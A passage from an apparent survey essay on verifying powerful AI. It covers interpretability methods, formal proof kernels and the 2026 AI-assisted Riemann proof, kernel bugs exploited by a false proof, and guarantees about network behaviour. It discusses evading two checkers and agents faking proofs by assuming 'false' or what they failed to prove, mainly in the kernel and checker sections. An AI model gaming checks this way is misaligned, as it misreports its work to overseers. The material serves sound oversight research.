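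Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list. It computes the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. This is good evidence for their explanation because the mistakes follow from the circuit's use of averaging.

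The main drawback is that a sparse model takes, by the researchers' estimate, 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers could make larger sparse models more capable without making them harder to read, but had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power would have to settle for a much weaker model, which would probably lose the ability to invent long before it lost simple skills such as closing brackets.

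The researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with connections that translate between the two at each layer, so that people could study the sparse model to learn about the existing one. Developers would not have to deploy the sparse model, which is weaker, but the early results covered only simple behaviours. The connections also add another translation that could be wrong.

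Some legibility may be easier to achieve. Cammarata's retrained image network had readable neurons without being sparse in this way, though readable neurons don't guarantee a readable algorithm.

### Turning a network into a program

Unlike a list of words, a program can define a new concept exactly. Someone could write the pizza method in a few lines of code that take the midpoint of two positions on a circle and find the nearest line. A reader could run the code and see what it does without having a name for the idea.

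In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues automatically extracted programs from small recurrent networks, which update a list of activations as they read their input. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether to carry a 1, so its activations should fall into two groups, even if they look complicated. The method looks for such groups or for a regular grid, replaces the activations with bits or whole numbers, and searches for a simple formula that gives each new state from the previous one. It then writes the result as Python code.

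The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve when asked to write the program directly. GPT-4 is a very old model, and the tasks all had known solutions. The lasting result is that the method extracted the programs from the networks, without human code to imitate. Researchers have since begun to extract programs from small transformers too, but only for simple tasks such as counting and sorting.

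This approach works when the network's activations behave like a few bits or whole numbers. A network that recognises faces, or judges which line of a proof looks promising, may combine thousands of weak clues. An exact program for such a network could be as hard to read as its weights.

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a more ambitious version in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025). The goal is a symbolic model of the world that is separate from any agent and organised into concepts people can study one at a time. Ruthenis expects this to be possible partly because of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. If the world divides naturally into parts that interact through small summaries, a good model of it should divide the same way.

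Such a model would resemble Olah's microscope, but it would be readable from the start. People could look up an unfamiliar concept and trace its definition back to concepts they know. The model would contain no agent that could have a hidden aim. But nobody has built one, and the proposal depends on finding a learning method that produces well-organised symbols instead of another mass of weights. Like Olah's microscope, it would miss inventions that come from search.

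### Legg's theorem on simple predictors

A mathematical result seems to count against any plan to make powerful predictors simple. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved it in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem measures the complexity *K* of a predictor or a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It concerns sequences of 0s and 1s, and counts a predictor as successful on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. If a computable predictor *p* succeeds on every computable sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

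*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *n*.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor *p* always gets wrong. At each step, a program runs *p* on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. For example, if *p* first predicts 0 and after that always predicts a repeat of the last digit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program consists of *p* and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. A predictor that handles every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of nearly *n* or more.

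Legg's theorem rules out a short, computable program that can learn to predict everything, however complicated, so there is a limit to how general a one-page prediction algorithm could be. Legg also proved that, beyond some level of complexity, a given system of mathematical axioms can't prove that any particular predictor can learn to predict everything up to that level.

The theorem doesn't rule out a readable model of our world. It applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a certain complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. A world-model has to work in only one world, and a tool for inventing antibiotics in only a small part of it. The theorem doesn't establish how complex that world or that part is.

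A long program can also be readable if people can study it one part at a time, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a long predictor can be divided this way. The shortest program for a task might be too dense for anyone to follow. The theorem also doesn't cover running time, so even a short predictor could be too slow to use.

The practical worry is still reasonable, because a model that predicts the world well will have to store many facts about it. Ruthenis's world-model would probably be enormous. Whether people could use it would depend on how well it was organised, and Legg's theorem doesn't settle that.

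### Tests that do not rely on the translator

Someone who uses any of these methods needs to check independently whether the translation is right. A readable explanation is especially persuasive, even when it is wrong. For example, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected hypotheses about how a model's behaviour had changed during training. Those that a language model wrote by summarising the records got the highest ratings for helpfulness and clarity.

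The researchers then asked AI judges to tell apart samples from different stages of training, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Only 21% of the language model's hypotheses met the study's standard for being clear and useful for prediction, compared with 45% of hypotheses from single features of a sparse autoencoder and 90% of those from groups of related features. The explanations people would probably have chosen were the least useful. To reduce the risk that the judges shared the translator's biases, the study used three families of models and checked some hypotheses with people.

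The same kind of comparison could work for any method in this section. As in the prediction test Kim and colleagues suggest for teaching, a person or another developer's model would use the translation to predict what the network does on new problems. They should do better than people who have seen only examples of the network's past behaviour.

Interventions can test a translation more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and replaced related words throughout the description, then used the two versions to calculate a change to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The result depends on the second network, which turns words back into activations, but not on anyone's opinion of the description.

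Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that requires no human explanation. If two components have the same function, one should be able to replace the other without much effect on the network's behaviour. So when an explainer gives two components the same description, researchers can check it by swapping them. This would catch descriptions that group components with different functions, but it could miss a description that gives a whole group the same wrong function.

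Planted secrets and networks with known programs provide a correct answer to check a decoder's output against. But people chose those answers, so they consist of concepts people already have. A decoder could find every planted secret and still fail on a concept the network developed by itself.

An extracted program is the easiest translation to test, because researchers can run it in place of the network. They should try unfamiliar inputs and compare intermediate steps as well as answers, since two programs can add up whole numbers in different ways and get the same total.

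A further problem is that a capable translator can predict a network's answers without understanding the network. Suppose an AI agent predicts that a network will answer a new mathematics problem with 408. If 408 is the correct answer, we can't tell from the prediction whether the agent understood the network or just solved the problem itself.

The network's mistakes are much more informative. There are usually many ways to get a problem wrong, so predicting a particular wrong answer requires knowing something about the method behind it. The explanation of the bracket circuit, for example, correctly predicted failures on long lists. For an inventive system, an examiner could choose problems just beyond what the system can solve and ask the translator to predict, without seeing the system's answers, where each attempt will go wrong.

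## How far a small verified checker can be trusted against a stronger system

People can sometimes rely on an AI system's answer without translating its internals, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn would succeed at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

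A checker is a simple program that accepts or rejects the work of a more capable system. A checker that works correctly and tests the right thing would let people use inventions from a system whose internals they can't understand.

### Checking that no answer exists

A program's report that no attack on a network can succeed is harder to check than a pair of factors, because there is no attack to examine. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) addresses this problem for solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. Anyone can check a solution that a solver finds, but checking a report that none exists requires a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a checker can follow.

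As a toy example, suppose a party has four rules:

1. Ann comes or Ben comes.
2. Ann comes or Ben stays away.
3. Ann stays away or Ben comes.
4. Ann stays away or Ben stays away.

No guest list satisfies all four rules, and a certificate can show this in two steps. The first step concludes that Ann comes and cites rules 1 and 2. If she stayed away, rule 1 would require Ben to come and rule 2 would require him to stay away. The second step cites that conclusion and rules 3 and 4. Since Ann comes, rule 3 requires Ben to come and rule 4 requires him to stay away, which is a contradiction.

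Someone could try all four lists for two guests, but there are about 10³⁰ lists for 100 guests, and finding the right steps could take a very sophisticated solver. The checker still doesn't have to search, because every step is labelled with the rules it uses. It may have a lot to read, though, as the largest certificates in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes.

Philipp had AI agents write several checkers and prove them sound, meaning that they never accept a certificate for a false claim. The solvers don't need to be reliable, since a wrong answer won't have a valid certificate. This precaution seems worthwhile, because the project found errors in five solvers, including the widely used z3, and in three existing checkers.

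### Proof assistants

A proof assistant applies the same idea to mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

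The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every step. Suppose a proof has established that the square of any even number is even, and that 6 is even. A rule of logic then allows the conclusion that 36 is even, and the kernel checks that the step fits the rule. This check doesn't depend on whether the step is useful or where the argument is going, so the kernel can check proofs by a mathematician far better than anyone alive.

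The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the checker's verdict to be reliable. For Lean, this includes the kernel, the software and hardware that run it, the axioms, and the formal statement of the theorem. It does not include the AI that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject the proof if the AI makes a mistake.

AI has removed most of the labour from writing formal proofs. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years and wrote about 500,000 lines to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines.

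### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by more than a constant times √*x* log *x*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The same files prove the generalised hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

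A person reading the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at one line per minute would need about 140 years of full-time work, while computers needed hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file had compiled by that evening and that nanoda, an independently written kernel, had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published nine days earlier by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians.

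1. *Does the formal statement say what people mean?* The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could give the same name to an easier claim. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched it exactly.
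4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several others written in different programming languages.

Lean also allows authors to add axioms, so an author could easily assume the result instead of proving it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein found that it proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it.

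### What mathematicians could learn from it

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, they had already proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of those conclusions now hold.

They also know roughly where the argument comes from. Alpöge says it descends from Stepanov's proof of a similar result for function fields, where functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of moving information between different kinds of symmetric function. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*, or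 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

But the outline is not enough to follow the proof. Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long at the moment" and still has to understand it properly, though he expects it to become much simpler. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so they cast no doubt on the theorem, but the guide has yet to put those parts of the argument in a form that number theorists could read.

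The 76,000-line version is faster to check but may not help readers much. At a minute per line, reading it would still take about 32 working weeks, and someone who had confirmed that every line was valid might have no idea why the proof works.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but says the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it still considers their principles valid, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". By this standard, the Lean proof has met the condition of correctness, and mathematicians are still working towards the understanding needed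 for broad acceptance.

People have understood other AI results much faster. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is like the party problem, but with up to three alternatives in each rule. The refutation also came with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation and the Riemann proof both came from AI and passed a kernel, so neither fact can explain why the Riemann proof is taking longer to understand. Its length and the amount of mathematics it draws on seem more likely reasons.

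Formal proof may also weaken the incentive to explain. In September 2026, Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity that people were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they had written an understandable account of it. When referees had to read a proof before anyone believed it, authors had a strong reason to make it readable.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

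All of this depends on the kernel. Both Lean's kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how a supposed disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean lets users define new kinds of object, such as a tree made from a list of smaller trees. When a definition uses one kind of object inside another, the kernel first rewrites it in a simpler form. Any unused part of the definition could disappear during this rewriting before the kernel had checked it. The supposed disproof hid an invalid expression in such a part.

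Nanoda did check that part, but the old version didn't check one detail of expressions that extract a piece of a larger structure. The hidden expression relied on this omission.

Kumar's false proof could have been of any statement, because once a kernel accepts a single contradiction, every statement follows, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true, and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, and a fix for the nanoda bug was already available.

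De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the attack needed a separate bug in each kernel. This is true, but a second checker gives less protection against a clever adversary than against accidents. Suppose each checker misses one error in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one accidental error in a million. But a system trying to get past both can search for an error that both miss. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

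Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too much. Other proof assistants start with a few basic principles and build everything else from them, including definitions like the tree. This is laborious, but it keeps those constructions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. He recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

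That last point weakened within two days. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura, it found several, and nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a false theorem someone had believed, but they show that a second kernel can help.

The search for bugs continued through August. Lean's release notes divide the resulting fixes into two kinds. Some bugs required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could do damage anyway. Exporting the proof and checking it separately did not protect against the others unless an external checker such as nanoda was also used. Hulin had found a bug of the first kind in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for an earlier version of Lean (2026).

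AI systems are therefore good at finding such bugs when people ask them to. It is less clear how often they would exploit one unasked. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports seeing no AI agent do so in Lean, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. AI systems have cheated in simpler ways with other tools. Philipp cites a coding agent that assumed what it had failed to prove and then claimed success, and a model that learned to assume "false", from which any statement can be proved. A good checker should reject both tricks, but only if someone has configured it to disallow extra assumptions.

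### Kernels that come with a proof

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but can't show that none remain. Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem. In July, he began with a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow. The better solution was to prove once that the whole program was correct.

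Claude wrote the resulting kernel, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets everything in Lean as a set. Each statement becomes a set, and a proof of it becomes a member of that set. "False" becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of "False", the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

Lean began to include con-leche, a verified kernel, in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel. Its verification rules out false theorems caused by mistakes in the kernel's own code. It also rules out a contradiction in Lean's logic itself, provided that set theory is consistent.

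A correct program can still fail because of a fault in the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, or in the runtime, which handles basic jobs such as memory and large numbers while the program runs. In April, *who watches the watchers* by kirancodes showed that a crafted 156-byte ZIP file could cause a memory overflow in the Lean runtime used by a program that its developers had proved correct.

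In September, Ilunga used another runtime bug to make Lean display check marks beside a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug was in a function for cutting up strings of text, not in the kernel's rules. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof two months later. Nanoda's acceptance was therefore valuable evidence, because nanoda is written in a different language, Rust, and does not rely on Lean's runtime.

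Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would probably not pass both checkers.

Even the code that prints the verdict is part of the trusted base. In one of Philipp's tests, a checker passed verification even though someone had swapped two commands at the end, which made it print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The proof covered only the checker's reasoning, so it missed the swap. Philipp extended the proof to cover most of the printing step, but the few functions that display the result still have to be trusted.

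### Who checks the checker

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Another checker could examine the proof, but then someone would have to trust that checker. Con-leche could also check the proof itself, but if con-leche is faulty, it might approve a faulty proof.

Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the kernels that certified it, which makes the verification look even more circular. But the official kernel and nanoda, which do not come from Claude, also accepted the proof. Anyone who distrusts con-leche can ignore its result and still have strong evidence.

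Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what this process can achieve. It applies to any formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning it contains no contradiction, it can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would not be reassuring anyway.

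Under the theorem, people can still prove that a kernel follows the rules of its logic, and a stronger system can still prove a weaker one consistent. But Lean, if it is consistent, can't prove without further assumptions that its full logic is safe. Con-leche's proof therefore assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Hales explains that translating this kind of logic into set theory takes slightly more than the usual axioms of mathematics, namely a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large for those axioms to guarantee. Mathematicians have studied these cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence, but not proof, that assuming them is consistent.

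The regress of checkers ends in a few assumptions that are not certain, but that people have good reasons to believe and can test in different ways. The more independent the tests are, the more assurance they provide together. Six kernels accepted the short Riemann proof, but they are not all independent. Two are versions of the official kernel. A third, lean4lean, copied the official treatment of nested definitions and had the same bug in July. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche. That leaves roughly three independent lines of work, which is still far more checking than most published proofs receive.

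For a theorem, the remaining risk seems very small. A false theorem would pass only if all these programs missed a mistake in the proof, or if the foundations contained a contradiction that mathematicians have not found. In practice, people are much more likely to be mistaken about what the theorem means.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement (the specification) expresses what people intended.

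The Xena Project's post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but leaves out "positive", and whole numbers in Lean start at 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false, but Lean accepts it as a properly written statement.

People would notice a mistake that made a formal statement unprovable, because every attempt to prove it would fail. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no *n* would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of one or two lines. An AI told to find any proof that Lean's kernel accepts might well find that one.

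For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk was low because the statement is short and uses definitions that many people had already examined. Other statements depend on much more code. The Xena Project's post describes a draft statement of another Clay Institute problem, the Hodge conjecture, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thought the proof itself was the best evidence that the statement was right, since a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false.

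Sometimes the code given to the checker doesn't attempt a paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who read only that the paper was "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

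Philipp's project has the same weak point. Its agents can't edit a specification once people have approved it, but this also protects specifications that are wrong. Philipp considers the specifications the most important part of the remaining trusted base, and says "no tool can check them". AI can help by testing a specification on examples or translating it back into ordinary language, but a person still has to decide whether it matches what they want. This is easier for a theorem about prime numbers than for a claim like "the bridge is safe".

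### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A theorem's statement can be right even if its written proof hasn't been checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. Its AI had proved that a smooth flow can "blow up" in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof.

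Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared informal proofs with their Lean translations and found that they don't always match. Their first example is the simple claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. At *x* = 0, the wrong factorisation gives −1 instead of 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean proof compiled might have thought that the original proof was correct.

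The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives, which measure how rapidly it varies. To bound a given number of them, the paper uses four more derivatives of the function it comes from. The matching Lean result requires five more, so it is weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different method to bound the effects of pressure and reaches a different bound.

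These discrepancies do not cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper's intermediate steps, so the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. This seems right, because a process that rewards any valid Lean proof gives the AI no reason to preserve a faulty argument, or even a correct one that is hard to formalise.

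Bastounis and colleagues also argue more generally that faithfully translating mathematical text requires resolving ambiguities, and that this is harder than the halting problem. That is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. This general claim needs more caution, because such results apply to methods that must work on every possible text. They don't show that comparing one paper with one Lean proof is impossible. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described both discrepancies in just over three minutes each. They had told it where to look, and people then had to check its answers, but this suggests that AI could make such comparisons routine.

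How much a mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who wants to use the theorem needs only the Lean version, but someone who wants to learn why fluids can blow up will probably read the paper, which Lean has not checked. A reader may understand one and not the other, even though both reach the same conclusion. Explanations of a network can likewise match its answers without matching its steps.

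### What a verdict covers

A kernel checks only the finished proof. If the formal statement is right and the trusted base is sound, a theorem the kernel accepts is true, however the AI found the proof. The kernel's result for the Riemann hypothesis would have been the same if Claude had reached the proof by trying random steps.

The checker's verdict gives almost no information about how the proof was found. The Lean files record the working argument but not the failed attempts or the reason anyone tried chains of theta lifts. People know about that process from Alpöge, who describes combining two ideas from a simpler problem and guiding Claude towards a similar setting, until Claude "far outpaced" him. His account is valuable, but it hasn't been formally verified, and it can't explain what happened inside Claude when it suggested a chain of length √*X*.

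The checker's verdict is also weak evidence of how the system will behave elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A system can produce hundreds of valid formal proofs and still make elementary mistakes when no kernel is checking its work. A system with a hidden aim could likewise write honest proofs for years, because the checker would reject dishonest ones.

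Files that contain a valid proof might still do something harmful, because compiling Lean code can run programs inside it. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project post's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code on his computer in case it deleted his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a similar precaution with the Riemann proof by running the kernels on an exported copy that could not execute anything. The kernel checked every step of the argument, but people had to protect themselves from the rest of what the AI had written. Guaranteeing how an AI will behave in the world would require specifying much more than a theorem.

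## From checking an answer to proving something about the system

The kernels that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have accepted it from any author, so their accepting it gave almost no information about Claude. A simple auditor could also try to show something about the inventor. It is easiest to show that one of the inventor's outputs meets a rule, harder to show that a network stays within certain bounds on a whole set of inputs, and harder still to show that an AI's actions in the world are safe.

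### A certificate for each action

Outputs other than mathematical proofs can also come with a certificate. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an AI agent should attach a cryptographic proof to an action before carrying it out, to show that it follows an agreed policy.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. The policy is that the payment *p* must equal the invoice *i*, and that the supplier's number *s* must be 12 or 15. Gabbay's method turns this policy into an expression that equals zero only if the payment complies:

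(*p* − *i*)² + (*s* − 12)²(*s* − 15)²

Squares are never negative, so a mistake in one part can't cancel a mistake in the other. Paying 500 to supplier 15 for an invoice of 500 gives 0. Sending the same payment to supplier 13 gives 4, so it breaks the policy. A short cryptographic proof can then convince anyone that the result is zero without making them repeat the calculation. It can also keep the figures hidden if necessary.

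A company could enforce this rule by blocking every payment that lacks a certificate, without having to understand or trust the agent. It would still have to trust the figures that go into the calculation, since a forged invoice would pass. Gabbay also notes that a certificate can't show that the policy is the right one. The approach works only for harm that a rule can detect in a single action, and some harmful plans consist entirely of steps that look acceptable individually.

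### Proving how a network behaves on every input

To guarantee anything about a network, an auditor has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. David Dalrymple (davidad) argues that a program called a model-checker could do this even for a network that no one understands. Any property it proved would hold for the whole network, and people would need to understand only the small verified program that checks the proof.

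In a toy example of such a proof, a unit with weights 2 and −1 receives two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Its activation is highest, at 2, when the inputs are 1 and 0, and lowest, at −1, when they are 0 and 1. These two calculations prove that the activation stays between −1 and 2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

But the ranges this method proves can quickly become too wide to be useful. Suppose the next unit subtracts the activation from a copy of itself. The result is always 0, but a program that has kept only the range from −1 to 2 has to allow for one copy being 2 while the other is −1, so it reports a range from −3 to 3. In a large network, these overestimates can build up until the proved range includes every possible output. Trying the inputs one at a time avoids the problem but usually takes far too long. Dalrymple presents the feasibility of model-checking as a hypothesis,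 and it depends on finding proofs that are both short enough to run and strong enough to be useful.

Interpretability can help find such proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to shorten proofs about 151 tiny transformers. Each had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

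*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a level of performance the network is certain to reach. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A bad explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that proposed the explanation.

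The longest proof uses no explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 20 gets about 40 times as much as 17. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

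They also proved that if a network of this design is right about simpler lists, such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7, it must also be right about lists that mix them, such as 5, 9, 20, 7. Using these facts reduced the computation by a factor of about four million and still guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. Even shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group.

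| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but treating related effects separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A version with a cruder limit on leftover errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The last three proofs require about the same amount of computation but differ greatly in strength. Treating related effects separately allows for combinations that never occur, as with the two copies in the toy network. Taking out the variation these effects share doubled the guarantee.

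Short proofs also gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. This makes the method a useful test of explanations, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds them convincing. Researchers used it to compare rival explanations of the card-shuffling networks.

### Why the proofs have not scaled

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small leftover effects that no explanation covers. They replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation, and each replacement introduced only a small error. But to prove a limit on the total error, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. That limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

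*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how this happens from layer to layer:

new limit = *K* × old limit + error added at this layer

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the difference between two inputs. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of one layer. In practice, random errors often partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for this cancellation, and without one a proof can't rely on it.

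A second obstacle was that people had to write the proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one dictionary for many layers. The paper tests this on a children's-story language model with 33 million weights. The guarantees for the full model were still worthless, but those for individual layers were not.

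Much of the error came from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in a single feature. When they kept only the largest feature at each neuron, this crosscoder preserved 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. This should make proofs easier, but it is far from a guarantee about a model that can invent something.

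A guarantee of average accuracy would not rule out a hidden aim. Even in the tiny transformers, 95.3% accuracy allows wrong answers on nearly 800,000 lists, and a hidden aim could affect only a handful of them. The method can provide guarantees about anything that people can score formally, including rare failures, but to rule out a rare failure, the unexplained part of the model has to be too small to hide it.

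### Estimates in place of proofs

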